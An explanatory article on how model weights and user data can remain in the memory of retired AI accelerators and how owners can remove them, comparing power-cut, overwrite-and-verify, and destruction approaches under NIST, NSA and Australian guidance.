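# Leftover data in retired AI accelerators and how it is removed

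## What a retired AI accelerator contains and what sanitization means

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, together with its own memory and the board or module that carries it. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors. While an accelerator is running, its memory holds an AI model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, along with users' questions and documents and the model's replies. Weights need particular care because anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it.

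Nearly all of an accelerator's memory is volatile, so it loses its contents without power. Whether someone can recover data from an unplugged accelerator depends on how quickly the memory loses its contents, who gets hold of the hardware in the meantime, and what else in the machine keeps data.

### The path of the weights through a server

A model's weights start out as a file on a drive. In most servers this is a solid-state drive, which stores data as charge trapped in flash memory. The charge stays there without power, so this copy is non-volatile. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, makes a 140-gigabyte file.

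To run the model, the server first reads the file into main memory, which sits on modules plugged into the motherboard. Main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge that must be constantly renewed, so this second copy is volatile. Some servers skip this step and copy the file straight from the drive to the accelerator. Operating systems tend to leave recently read files in spare main memory, so the second copy can remain there long after loading finishes.

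The weights then cross a fast link into the accelerator's own memory, creating a third copy. This memory is also DRAM, so it is volatile too. It is either GDDR, which comes as separate chips on the board, or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks beside the processor. The copy tends to stay in place because reloading a large model takes time, and a popular model can occupy the same addresses for weeks. An accelerator often holds only part of a model. Nvidia's H100, a data center accelerator announced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the 140-gigabyte model must be split across at least two of them.

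To do the calculation, the accelerator copies small blocks of weights into SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, multiplies them by the user's data, and replaces them with the next blocks. This copy is volatile and small. The largest on-chip cache of an H100 holds 50 megabytes, well under a thousandth of the example model.

When a program ends, the software that manages the accelerator marks the program's memory as free. Marking alone does not change the charge in the cells, so any weights stored there remain until something writes over them or the power goes off.

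### Why DRAM forgets gradually

A DRAM cell consists of one capacitor and one transistor. The capacitor stores charge and holds tens of thousands of electrons when full. A full capacitor represents one value of the bit and an empty capacitor represents the other. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and a long shared wire called the bit line.

To read the cell, the memory chip sets the bit line to half the supply voltage, V/2, and then turns on the transistors of a whole row of cells at once. Charge flows between each capacitor and its bit line until their voltages match. The line's voltage shifts by

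ΔV = (V_cell − V/2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_line)

where V_cell is the voltage left in the cell, and C_cell and C_line are the capacitances of the cell and the line. The line has several times the capacitance of the cell, so the shift is small. A circuit at the end of the line, the sense amplifier, detects whether the shift went up or down and drives the line all the way to V or to zero. Because the transistor is still on, this also refills or empties the capacitor completely. Reading a row therefore restores it.

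Restoring the charge matters because the capacitor leaks even when the transistor is off. A full cell gradually loses its charge until the sense amplifier misreads it. To prevent this, the memory reads and restores every row, typically once every 32 or 64 milliseconds, in a process called refresh. Refresh stops when the memory loses power.

In a simple model, a full cell starts at voltage V and loses it exponentially, so that after a time t it has V × e^(−t/τ) left, where τ is a constant that is smaller for leakier cells. An ideal sense amplifier reads the cell correctly as long as more than V/2 remains, which gives a retention time of τ × ln 2, or about 0.7τ. The retention time is then about 0.07 seconds for a leaky cell with a τ of 0.1 seconds and about 7 seconds for a neighbor with a τ of 10 seconds.

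Real cells do not follow the exponential exactly, but they do differ this widely, because small manufacturing differences spread their leakage over orders of magnitude. Manufacturers have to set the refresh interval for the worst cells at the highest permitted temperature, so most cells can go far longer without refresh. When the power fails, the weakest cells flip first and errors accumulate, while a minority of cells keep their data well after the rest have lost it. How long this takes has to be measured for each type of memory. Cold slows the loss a great deal, which is why someone attempting a cold boot attack (reading memory shortly after a power cut) usually chills the chips first.

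When memory fully decays, every capacitor ends up empty. Chip designers let an empty capacitor stand for 0 in some regions and 1 in others, so the decayed memory reads as a fixed pattern of blocks rather than random noise. That pattern carries no information about the data. If the data looked random, about half its bits will still match the pattern by chance, so a report that half the bits "survived" can describe memory that has lost all its data.

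### GDDR, HBM and SRAM

GDDR and HBM use the same kind of cell but differ in where the cells are. GDDR comes in individually packaged chips that the manufacturer solders around the processor, and the wires between them run through the circuit board. Nvidia's L40S data center card has 48 gigabytes of GDDR. A technician can see, reach and cool each chip and, with the right tools, take it off the board.

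HBM puts the DRAM much closer to the processor, inside the same package. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thin DRAM dies, connects them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mounts the stack next to the processor. Well over a thousand data wires join each stack to the processor, all inside the package, so there are no memory chips to unsolder and no memory bus on the board to tap. HBM also runs hot because it sits next to a processor that may draw hundreds of watts. Heat speeds up leakage, so HBM should lose data faster in the first moments after a power cut than memory that was cool to begin with. As in other DRAM, individual cells still lose their data at different times.

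Unlike DRAM, SRAM needs no refresh while the power is on. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors, four of which form two small circuits that hold each other in one of two stable states. When the power goes off, only a little charge remains on the cell's internal wiring, much less than a DRAM capacitor holds. When power returns, each cell settles into one of the two states. If its old charge has gone, tiny imbalances between its transistors determine which, so the contents reflect how the chip was manufactured rather than its last workload.

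The board carries non-volatile parts as well, chiefly the flash chips that store its firmware, and the server around it has its drives.

### How accelerators leave their owner's control

*NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (Jetico, 2021) lists resale, donation, recycling and the return of leased equipment among the occasions when an organization should remove its data. Jetico sells wiping software and has storage drives in mind, but the list also fits accelerators. In most of these cases the hardware still works and the owner knows when it will leave, so the owner can run the sanitization procedure it chooses beforehand.

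Sanitizing a board before repair is harder, because a failed board may not start and its owner cannot overwrite memory that does not respond. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) notes that overwriting does not work on damaged media, and that equipment goes out for maintenance and upgrades throughout a system's life, not only at the end. The document is a public draft, released in July, of the standard US guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An accelerator can also change hands inside an organization, when a technician moves it to another server to replace a failed one.

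If an accelerator is stolen, the owner has no chance to prepare it. In a planned sale, days or weeks usually pass between the last power cut and a stranger getting access to the memory. A thief in the data center can choose how soon after the power cut to access the memory, and can use cooling spray to slow the loss of data.

The danger of leftover data is well documented for drives. *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, which Connolly wrote for the erasure company Blancco, describes badly wiped drives turning up at auctions, at swap meets and in dumpsters. It also cites Blancco's 2026 survey, in which more than 30% of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year and attributed a third of those leaks to redeployed drives or devices that still held data. Blancco has an interest in the figure, and the survey's category does not separate accelerators from laptops or disks.

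### What sanitization means

NIST published the final version of Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2 on September 26, 2025, replacing a revision from 2014. NIST defines sanitizing a device as making it infeasible to access the target data "for a given level of effort". The target data is whatever sensitive data the owner wants gone. Sanitization is therefore relative to an adversary, and memory can be sanitized against one adversary but not against a more capable one. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard described a range from someone at a keyboard with no special tools to a party with the most advanced laboratory methods, such as a nation state.

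*Clear*, one of three sanitization methods that NIST recognizes, uses software to sanitize every storage location that the user can address. It protects against "simple, non-invasive data recovery techniques", meaning attempts made through the interface available to an ordinary user. Clearing usually means overwriting the old values, or doing a factory reset if the device does not allow rewriting. On an accelerator, a program that fills all of the HBM or GDDR with zeros would be a clear. A clear does not cover storage that the user cannot address. For example, if the accelerator has replaced a faulty row of memory with a spare, the program can no longer reach the old row.

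Purge is a stricter level that makes recovery of the target data infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and leaves the device potentially reusable. Its techniques include overwriting and erasing through a device's dedicated sanitize commands, which reach areas that ordinary writing misses. Another is cryptographic erase, in which the owner erases the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place, unreadable. According to BitRaser, another erasure vendor, the final text restricts cryptographic erase to devices on which all the sensitive data was encrypted, and warns against it where a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

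Destroy meets the same laboratory standard as purge and also leaves the device unable to store data again. The techniques are disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverizing and shredding. Connolly reports that the final text advises against shredding and pulverizing for anything above the lowest security categories, because data is now stored so densely that a small fragment can hold a lot of it.

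The choice among them depends on how sensitive the data is and where the device is going. According to Connolly's summary, NIST prefers purge to clear wherever purge is possible. It recommends purge for devices that stay within the organization, accepts it for devices that leave with data of low or moderate sensitivity, and advises destruction for devices that leave after holding highly sensitive data. If accelerator memory counts the same way as a drive, an owner following this guidance who rates its weights as highly sensitive would not resell the accelerator.

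In principle, NIST's revised *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* cover volatile memory, since BitRaser notes that their definition of storage media includes RAM. But in the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard defined volatile storage as storage that loses its contents after power is removed, without mentioning how long that takes, and advised most organizations to concentrate on non-volatile storage. When NIST announced the guidelines, it explained that it had removed nearly all technique details and now refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitizing storage), to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard their own organization approves. Jetico's table of IEEE 2883 techniques covers hard disks, solid-state drives, optical discs and tape, but has no row for DRAM.

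The simplest procedure, cutting the power and waiting, does not fit clearly into any of these categories. It is not a clear, because it writes nothing and issues no command. It is a physical technique that leaves the memory reusable, so it would qualify as a purge, but only if no laboratory could recover the data after the wait. NIST also asks owners to verify that a procedure ran to completion and to validate that the result was good enough for the data in question. A power cut is easy to verify, but validating it requires knowing how the memory behaves afterward.

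People deciding what to do with retired accelerators can take one of three positions. The most relaxed is that cutting the power is enough, because DRAM and SRAM lose their contents long before a buyer, recycler or repair shop could read them. A more careful position is that the owner should overwrite the memory and check the result before release, because this takes little effort and does not depend on how fast the cells leak. The strictest is that owners should destroy, or never release, accelerators that have held the most valuable weights, because neither cutting the power nor overwriting the memory gives enough assurance that a well-equipped adversary could not recover data from somewhere on the board.

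## The view that cutting the power is enough

In the most relaxed view, volatile memory loses its data when the power is cut, so a separate wiping step adds work but no protection. Agencies that guard classified information have adopted versions of this reasoning, though they disagree about how long the owner has to wait after cutting the power.

### Official rules that accept a power cut

For almost eleven years, NIST accepted cutting the power as a way to sanitize DRAM. The first revision of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Regenscheid, Scholl and colleagues, 2014) gave the same instruction for both clearing and purging DRAM, which was to switch the device off, disconnect it from its power source, remove any battery, and leave the memory without power for at least five minutes. Taking the DRAM out of the device and waiting just as long also counted. A purge has to withstand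 a state-of-the-art laboratory, so NIST was in effect telling owners that even such a laboratory could not recover the data after five minutes without power.

The five-minute instruction for DRAM disappeared in 2025, when Chandramouli and Hibbard removed nearly all technique details from the second revision, including those for hard disks and phones. In their draft, they explained that removing the appendices on specific media would make the document last longer. An owner can no longer cite current NIST guidance for the five minutes, but the deletion isn't evidence that five minutes is too short. Some institutions still work from the first revision, including the University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC), whose *Data and Media Sanitization* guidance derives from it.

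Defenders of the power cut can also cite the draft's advice that most organizations should concentrate on non-volatile storage. That advice sets a priority for organizations whose drives hold far more data than their memory does, but it does not exempt memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard would let an owner dispose of any media without sanitizing it only if disclosing the data would harm nobody. Disclosing weights or customer data would cause harm, so cutting the power is enough under these guidelines only if a standard accepts it as sanitization.

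NIST now refers owners to outside standards, including IEEE 2883 and those of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Jetico lists no IEEE 2883 technique for DRAM, so the NSA's standards are the obvious ones to check. In December 2014, in the same week that NIST published its five-minute rule, NSA (2014) told its staff and contractors to sanitize DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs by removing the power, including any backup batteries. (An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and a volatile one loses that configuration without power.) The NSA set no waiting time, stating that "once power is removed, sanitization is instantaneous."

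This was a strong statement, and NSA had a lot to lose if it was wrong. The manual covered devices that had held anything from unclassified to top secret information, and it defined sanitization as preventing recovery "using any known technique or analysis". In a 2020 post to a cryptography mailing list, under the unrelated subject line *Ex-CIA Joshua Schulte Describes His Data/Crypto Hiding Prowess*, Jerry Leichter concluded from the sentence that NSA apparently did not consider some of the reported efforts to recover data from RAM "meaningful threats". That is a reasonable inference, but it rests on one sentence, which was physically wrong because DRAM loses its charge gradually.

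NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), issued on February 19, still allows power removal for DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs but drops the word "instantaneous". It now states that sanitization occurs within 60 minutes of removing the power, and the reference sheet at the end lists this as a minimum of one hour. NSA gives no reason for the change and cites no measurements to support the hour. Most likely, NSA now accepts that the loss takes time and chose a round figure with plenty of margin.

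Before a device can be released, NSA requires more than a power cut. Staff must also remove labels that show previous use or classification, then complete a review in which the owner weighs the risk and formally downgrades what remains to unclassified. The glossary describes sanitization as a process that leaves the device inoperable, which is hard to reconcile with the rule because memory works normally after a power cut. The same glossary counts making devices ready for reuse as a form of recycling, so it is unclear whether NSA means this description to apply to memory.

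Australia's figure, at least 10 minutes without power, falls between NIST's and NSA's. It comes from control ISM-0351 in the Information security manual's *Guidelines for media* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The control covers sanitizing volatile media at every classification from unclassified to top secret. For secret and top secret data, the directorate also requires overwriting. It says it applied a safety factor to the time recommended by research on preventing data recovery, but it does not name the research or give the size of the factor.

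The 10-minute figure is older than HBM. According to *ISM-0351*, a page on an unofficial site that tracks changes to the Australian controls, it was already in the controls in 2008. At that time an agency could either cut the power or overwrite the memory with a pattern and read it back. In December 2021 the directorate removed the choice and made the power cut the basic requirement. It evidently trusts the method, but the figure has stayed the same through several generations of memory. Only measurement can show how much margin remains, because that depends on how long modern cells hold their charge.

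### Why a few days should be enough

The simple model of a leaking DRAM cell shows why people who hold this view are so confident. In that model a cell's charge halves with every retention time T, so after a time t without power the share of the original charge that remains is

2^(−t/T)

A full cell holding 40,000 electrons has on average less than one left after 16 retention times. A better instrument can't help at that point, because there is no charge left to detect. A cell with a retention time of seven seconds reaches that point in under two minutes.

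The same arithmetic gives, for any wait, the longest retention time a cell can have and still end up with less than one electron.

| Wait without power | Where the wait comes from | Longest retention time among fully drained cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Kissel and colleagues | about 19 seconds |
| 10 minutes | Information security manual | about 38 seconds |
| 1 hour | NSA | just under 4 minutes |
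| 3 days | a quick resale | 4.5 hours |

Real cells depart from the model, so these figures are rough, but they are good enough to distinguish the official waits from the days without power in an ordinary sale. The Australian Signals Directorate says short-term remanence lasts up to minutes at room temperature. In the model, a cell with a retention time of five minutes would still have a quarter of its charge after the 10-minute Australian wait and about ten electrons after the NSA's hour, but nothing after three days. The official waits are therefore enough only if few cells hold charge that long or nobody has the equipment to read a partly drained cell, while a delay of days is enough without either assumption.

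A quarter-full cell would be difficult to read in any case. The chip's own sense amplifiers would register it as empty and drain it completely, and refresh would do the same to such cells in every row. A refurbisher who switches the board on to test it therefore removes whatever charge was left in the decayed cells. A laboratory trying to recover the data would have to measure the charge before anyone powered up the memory.

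Extreme cold could extend this schedule, since the directorate allows for remanence lasting hours in those conditions. Retired accelerators are not normally kept that cold. They go from a warm data center to a storeroom, a truck and a buyer's workshop, and an attacker who wanted to chill them would have to reach them soon after shutdown. For a planned sale or lease return, the owner can keep the hardware locked up until that period has passed.

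Apart from time, cutting the power has practical advantages over wiping with software. It works on a board that no longer starts, and it clears faulty rows that a program can no longer address. It also doesn't rely on the manufacturer having implemented an erase command correctly, a dependence that Chandramouli and Hibbard count as a drawback of dedicated sanitize commands. It leaves the accelerator fit for resale. The hardware will usually sit unplugged for more than an hour anyway, so the method requires almost nothing extra.

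### What has to be true of the hardware

This argument works only if the power is completely off. Restarting a server interrupts the supply briefly or not at all, and a server that is shut down but still plugged in powers some of its parts. The NSA therefore tells staff to remove backup batteries, and to hold down the power button after unplugging the equipment so that its capacitors discharge before anyone takes it apart. An owner who relies on the rule should count the hour from that moment and record the time. The record matters most when a technician moves an accelerator straight from one server to another, because the memory may then be without power for only a few minutes.

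In some servers, cutting the power can create a lasting copy of the data. Certain main memory modules have flash chips and a backup power supply, and they save the contents of their DRAM to the flash when the power fails. The saved data could include model weights that were passing through main memory on their way to the accelerator. A technician who mistook such a module for ordinary DRAM would apply the power-removal rule and leave the data intact.

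The argument also assumes that the data was only ever in volatile parts. NSA limits its rule to those parts and names several kinds of RAM for which removing power is not enough, including magnetoresistive, ferroelectric and resistive RAM. Computers use them much like ordinary RAM, but these memories store bits as physical states that persist without power. For other solid-state storage, including flash, NSA's standard options are to disintegrate the device in approved equipment or to burn it above 500°C.

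An accelerator board carries both volatile memory and non-volatile chips. If it had processed classified data, its HBM would count as cleared under NSA's rules after an hour without power, but any flash chip that had stored some of that data would have to be disintegrated or incinerated. NSA staff already separate the circuit board of a hybrid hard drive from its magnetic disks and sanitize each under its own rule. The same approach would let an accelerator's owner keep the processor and its memory, provided someone could find and remove the non-volatile chips without damaging the rest. How often an owner would need to do this depends on whether those chips ever store anything sensitive.

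The owner can find out which parts are volatile by asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists a product's memories and whether each keeps its contents without power. NSA recommends requesting one when the owner cannot identify the memory in a device. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest consulting these statements before buying equipment, since some products are easier to sanitize than others, but they caution that vendors describe volatility in different ways. The statement also does not list what data the server's software wrote to each part.

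The last assumption is that data leaves no lasting trace in a memory cell. The calculation above covers only the charge on the capacitor. If holding the same bit for months changed the cell itself, the change would remain after the charge had drained. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some volatile media undergo physical changes when they store static data for long periods, and gives the example of an encryption key that a device loads into the same location at every start. Model weights that occupy the same addresses for weeks fit that description fairly well. The NSA manual makes no such exception for DRAM or SRAM, although it has special rules for monitors with burned-in images.

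## The view that memory should be overwritten and checked before release

People who want owners to overwrite memory before release usually accept that DRAM loses its data without power, but they object that a power cut leaves no evidence. An unplugged board looks the same after ten seconds as after ten days, so an owner retiring thousands of boards has to trust that technicians fully disconnected every one for long enough. With overwriting, a program checks each board by writing known values to its memory, reading them back and reporting whether they match. If they match, the old data is gone, no matter how slowly the memory cells leak charge or how briefly the power was off.

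One overwrite is enough in DRAM because a write fills or empties the capacitor completely. Overwriting would not reverse any physical change caused by holding the same bit for months. Operators used to overwrite hard drives in as many as 39 passes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they add very little protection.

Control ISM-0352 in Australia's Information security manual requires agencies to overwrite all of any volatile media that held secret or top secret data at least once with a random pattern and then read it back, in addition to leaving it without power for 10 minutes. When agencies could still choose between the two methods, the overwrite option called for "an arbitrary pattern" in 2008 and 2010 and a random one by 2015, according to *ISM-0351*.

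Overwriting memory with a random pattern allows a better check than overwriting it with zeros. Decayed memory already reads as zeros in many places, so finding zeros afterward does not show that the overwrite put them there. Some accelerators can also compress repetitive data on its way to memory, so writing zeros might reach only some of the cells.

### The procedure

An owner can overwrite an accelerator's memory with a short program that works as follows.

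1. Stop all other work on the accelerator and record the board's serial number.
2. Request memory from the driver in large blocks, then in smaller ones when a request fails, until the driver has no more to give.
3. Pick a new random seed. For every address, compute a value from the seed and the address, and write it there.
4. Return to the first address, compute each value again and compare it with what the memory returns.
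5. Log the number of bytes tested, the number of mismatches and their addresses, the seed, the program version and the time against the serial number.

The program can recompute every value from the seed, so it doesn't need to store a second copy of the pattern for comparison. If it wrote nothing to an 80-gigabyte memory, about five of the 20 billion 32-bit words would match by chance, and the rest would show up as errors.

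The program should fill the whole memory before it reads anything back. Accelerators hold recently written data in on-chip cache, so reading each block right after writing it might test only the cache. By the end of the fill, an H100's 50-megabyte cache can hold only a small part of the pattern, from the end. Reading from the beginning should then push that part out to DRAM before the program reads it.

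In theory this takes almost no time. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second between its processor and its HBM, so one pass over 80 gigabytes takes

80 GB ÷ 3,000 GB/s ≈ 0.027 seconds

and writing plus reading takes just over 0.05 seconds. Real runs are slower. DRAM reaches its peak speed only in long unbroken transfers, and it loses time to refresh, to opening new rows and to switching between writing and reading. The program must also start up, claim the memory and compute the pattern. It should do that computing on the accelerator, because sending 80 gigabytes from the server's main processor at 50 gigabytes a second would take 1.6 seconds.

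One test in NVIDIA's *Memtest Diagnostic* fills each memory location with its own address and checks the result. On an A100, an older accelerator with 40 gigabytes of memory, this takes less than a second, compared with about 0.05 seconds at peak bandwidth. A more elaborate test that makes 32 passes takes about 155 seconds. Even if a wipe took that long, an owner could wipe all eight accelerators in a typical server at the same time within minutes.

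### Programs that can do it

The Australian manual refers readers to two Stanford University programs for testing graphics memory, MemtestG80 and MemtestCL. Both are poor choices for a current accelerator. MemtestG80 runs only on Nvidia GPUs. MemtestCL uses OpenCL, a programming interface that several manufacturers support, but its public code last changed in August 2014. Its documentation, *MemtestCL open source edition*, lists graphics cards from around 2010 as supported hardware. By default, MemtestCL tests 128 megabytes, less than 0.2% of an H100's memory. Users can request more, but according to the documentation, drivers severely restrict how much memory an OpenCL program can use.

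MemtestG80 may also give incorrect results. In *MemtestCL vs MemtestG80*, a thread on the programs' user forum, a user named Philippe reported many memory errors from MemtestG80 but none from MemtestCL on the same Nvidia GPU. Another user saw the same and presumed that MemtestG80 was broken. Two forum posts are weak evidence, but an owner can't certify a wipe with a program that may report errors in good memory.

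A better starting point is *cuda_memtest* from Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf, a German research center. Developers there took over an abandoned University of Illinois program in 2013 and adapted it to newer Nvidia hardware. The tool also runs on AMD GPUs, according to its entry in a research software directory.

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) includes two memory tests. Nvidia's *GPU Memory Plugin* describes the quicker one, which writes five fixed patterns in turn and checks each. The last pattern is all zeros, so the tested memory ends up blank. By default, the test covers only 75% of the memory, though an operator can raise the percentage. On an 80-gigabyte accelerator, the default could leave 20 gigabytes untouched, enough to hold 10 billion weights at two bytes each.

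The slower test, *Memtest*, alternates between two random-pattern tests for ten minutes by default. It also skips any accelerator with less than 75% of its memory free. NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Plugins* warns: "Do not treat a skipped result as a pass." According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics*, Memtest runs only in the longest of four standard suites, which can take up to 2.25 hours on a server with eight GPUs. The quicker test is part of a suite that finishes within 10.5 minutes on the same server.

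Nvidia built these tests to find faulty hardware, and a pass covers only the memory the test could allocate. At their default settings, they don't meet the Australian requirement to overwrite memory "in its entirety". An owner who wants to meet it has to change the settings or write a small program like the one above, and check the number of bytes tested.

### What an overwrite misses

Even a careful wiping program can't overwrite all of an accelerator's memory. The driver and firmware reserve part of it, which NVIDIA's documentation for *nvmlMemory_v2_t* lists separately from free and used memory. Red Hat's *What is the significance of "FB memory usage" and "BAR1 memory usage"* gives an example from March 2025 in which a card with 23,034 mebibytes of memory reserved 556 of them, or 2.4%. The same share of an H100's memory would be nearly two gigabytes. Programs don't normally load weights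 into the reserved area, but a driver update could change its size or position, and the newly reserved memory might still hold data from an earlier program. The wiping program also can't overwrite the memory that holds its own code while it runs.

Faulty rows are a smaller gap in overwriting. Recent Nvidia accelerators have spare rows in every bank of DRAM and use them to replace rows that start to fail. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* explains that a replacement takes effect when the GPU resets and lasts for the rest of its life. After that, the overwriting program cannot reach the failing row, which keeps whatever it held until the power goes off.

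The A100 and H100 allow up to 512 such replacements, according to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors. If each row holds one or two kilobytes, the lost rows contain at most about a megabyte, or half a million of the 70 billion weights in the example model. That is too little to run the model but enough to hold a customer's document. Older GPUs retired whole pages of memory instead. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* describes how the driver stores the addresses of bad pages in the InfoROM, a small non-volatile memory on the board, and blocks all programs from using those pages.

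Programs also can't access ECC bits, which let the memory controller detect and repair errors. This matters less, because the controller calculates new ECC bits whenever it writes data, replacing the old ones. The read-back tests these bits only indirectly, since the controller uses them to check the data and doesn't pass them on.

Overwriting DRAM also replaces most of what is in on-chip memory. The 80 gigabytes of new data written to an H100 pass through its 50-megabyte cache, enough to fill it about 1,600 times. The overwriting program has less control over the smaller memories inside each processing unit, such as registers and first-level caches. Nvidia's quicker memory test can check the first-level cache, but only if the operator turns that check on.

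Software cannot overwrite the memory of a board that no longer starts. Such failures sometimes involve the memory itself, though not often. In *Memory Test on a PC GPU*, an Nvidia forum thread, a contributor who monitors nightly test runs on hundreds of GPUs reported that memory failures were rare and about as frequent as failures in the servers' main memory. A board that starts but returns data different from what was written is also a problem. A cell that always reads 1 may be stuck because of a defect, or it may have ignored the write and kept an old bit, and one read-back cannot distinguish the two. Under the Australian rules, agencies must destroy media that they cannot sanitize or verify.

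### Verification, validation and certificates

NIST asks owners to verify and then validate a wipe. For an overwrite, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe verification as checking the program's completion status, any errors or anomalies, and the health of the device. Validation is the organization's decision to accept or reject the result. If it rejects the result, it has to use a different technique or a stricter method.

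An accelerator could easily pass verification and fail validation. For example, Nvidia's quicker test, run at its default setting on an 80-gigabyte board, might finish as planned and report no errors after covering only 60 gigabytes. Chandramouli and Hibbard's reasons to question a wipe include too narrow a scope and errors that have made part of the storage inaccessible on a device that seems to work normally. The second reason applies to an accelerator with replaced rows. The person validating the wipe should therefore check how many bytes the program tested and how many rows the accelerator has replaced. Arch Linux's manual page for *nvidia-smi*, Nvidia's command-line management program, lists a query for replaced rows.

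NIST's guidance on read-back is less strict than Australia's. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft described elaborate sampling of a device's contents after a clear or purge as unnecessary unless the organization requires it, and BitRaser reports the same of the final text. Reading back a large drive can take hours, so sampling takes considerable time. But a full read-back on an accelerator takes seconds and is the main evidence that the overwrite reached the memory.

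The final step is to issue a certificate. NIST's sample form has fields for the manufacturer, model and serial number, the sanitization method and technique, the program and its version, how staff verified the result, and who did the work, where and when, with a signature. Organizations can generate these records automatically. Oracle publishes a sample from its own erasure software that lists start and end times, 2 minutes and 21 seconds apart, and each component's serial number, size, erasure level and status.

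The certificate should list each type of memory separately, because overwriting the HBM does nothing to the flash chips on the same board, and a form that treats the accelerator as one item could mislead a buyer or auditor. The certificate is also only as reliable as the person and program that produced it. A dishonest contractor could report a clean result without touching the memory, so the certificate mainly guards against mistakes. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that certificates show only which devices someone sanitized. To find out whether any were missed, the organization has to track its equipment from the day it arrives.

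### Whether an overwrite adds anything to a power cut

People who rely on cutting the power to clear memory reply that overwriting and checking achieve very little once a board has been unplugged for days, because the cells have no charge left to replace. A successful read-back at that stage shows that the memory works, but it would give the same result if the old data had already vanished. Starting the board may even overwrite the memory without a wiping program, if the controller writes fresh ECC bits and data at boot.

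They can also point out that a power cut clears most of the data that an overwrite misses. An owner who overwrites the memory therefore still needs to cut the power, but one who cuts the power for several days may not need to overwrite. The agencies' rules partly support this, since the NSA doesn't ask for an overwrite of DRAM and Australia asks for one only at the secret level and above.

This reply is convincing for a board that has certainly spent days without power. It is weaker when the interval is short or unknown, because an overwrite removes the data however long the power was off. A record of when staff unplugged each board would also be evidence, but staff must fill it in correctly, while a wiping program can write its log automatically.

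How much work a wipe takes depends mostly on when it is done. If it is the last job a server runs before shutdown, it takes a few minutes of machine time and almost no labor. Wiping boards already in storage is much more work, because someone has to reinstall each one in a compatible server, and many data center accelerators are modules that don't fit an ordinary computer.

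## The view that some accelerators should be destroyed or never released

Some owners may not trust a power cut or an overwrite to erase their most valuable weights. They can destroy an accelerator after its last job or keep it permanently, either for less demanding in-house work or in locked storage. Few owners would do this with every accelerator, so the question is whether any of them justify it.

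### The value of the weights

A leaked model can be worth far more than the accelerator it leaked from. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words.

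The owner also can't undo a leak of model weights the way it can change a stolen password. Strangers who have copied the weights can run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

Weights are easier to contain than an AI developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and can be shared in a brief conversation. Weights are very large files, so an owner can realistically try to account for every copy, including any in retired hardware.

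Someone who wants weights this valuable may also be able to afford the laboratory attacks that a purge has to withstand. Owners cannot test a purge against equipment they don't know exists. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also gives the older example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method that researchers published in the late 1980s. IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it then.

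An owner who destroys the whole board doesn't need to know which parts keep data or what a laboratory could read from them. Chandramouli and Hibbard make a related point about emerging types of media, which owners may have to destroy if nobody has yet found an effective way to sanitize them.

However, even a secret method can't recover charge that has drained away after a few days without power. The NSA, which probably knows more than most about laboratory attacks, relies on its one-hour wait even for DRAM that has held top secret data. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that overwriting typically hinders recovery even by state-of-the-art techniques. The case for destruction therefore depends on whether data might remain through a lasting physical change in the memory cells or in the board's non-volatile chips.

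### Australia's rule on static data

Under control ISM-0835 in Australia's Information security manual, some top secret volatile media keeps its classification even after an agency has cut the power and overwritten the memory. This applies if the media stored static data for an extended period, or if a system repeatedly stored or wrote data at the same memory location for an extended period.

The manual's examples include an encryption key that a device loads into the same location at every start, and an image that a device displays for months and holds in volatile memory throughout.

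Weights in an accelerator that serves a popular model fit this wording, because they stay unchanged in the same place while the model is in use. If the server restarts, software that loads the same file in the same order may well put the weights back in the same place, as happens with the encryption key. The manual doesn't define "extended period", but the image example suggests that months are enough.

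It is less clear how the rule applies to other uses of an accelerator. Training changes the weights constantly but writes to the same locations over and over. Read literally, the rule would cover that, along with almost any computer memory in regular use. But the example of an unchanging key suggests that the Australian Signals Directorate meant repeated identical data. Users' questions would rarely count, because new requests soon replace old ones. Most of the on-chip SRAM wouldn't count either, because blocks of weights pass through it quickly.

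Model weights differ from the manual's examples in how much a thief would have to recover. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and each recovered bit halves the work of guessing the rest. A person can recognize an image from faint, patchy traces. A model has billions of weights, and a thief would probably need to read a large share of them fairly accurately. ISM-0835 applies regardless of the amount of data, so an agency couldn't use this difference to justify releasing an accelerator, but a company deciding whether to copy the rule could reasonably consider it.

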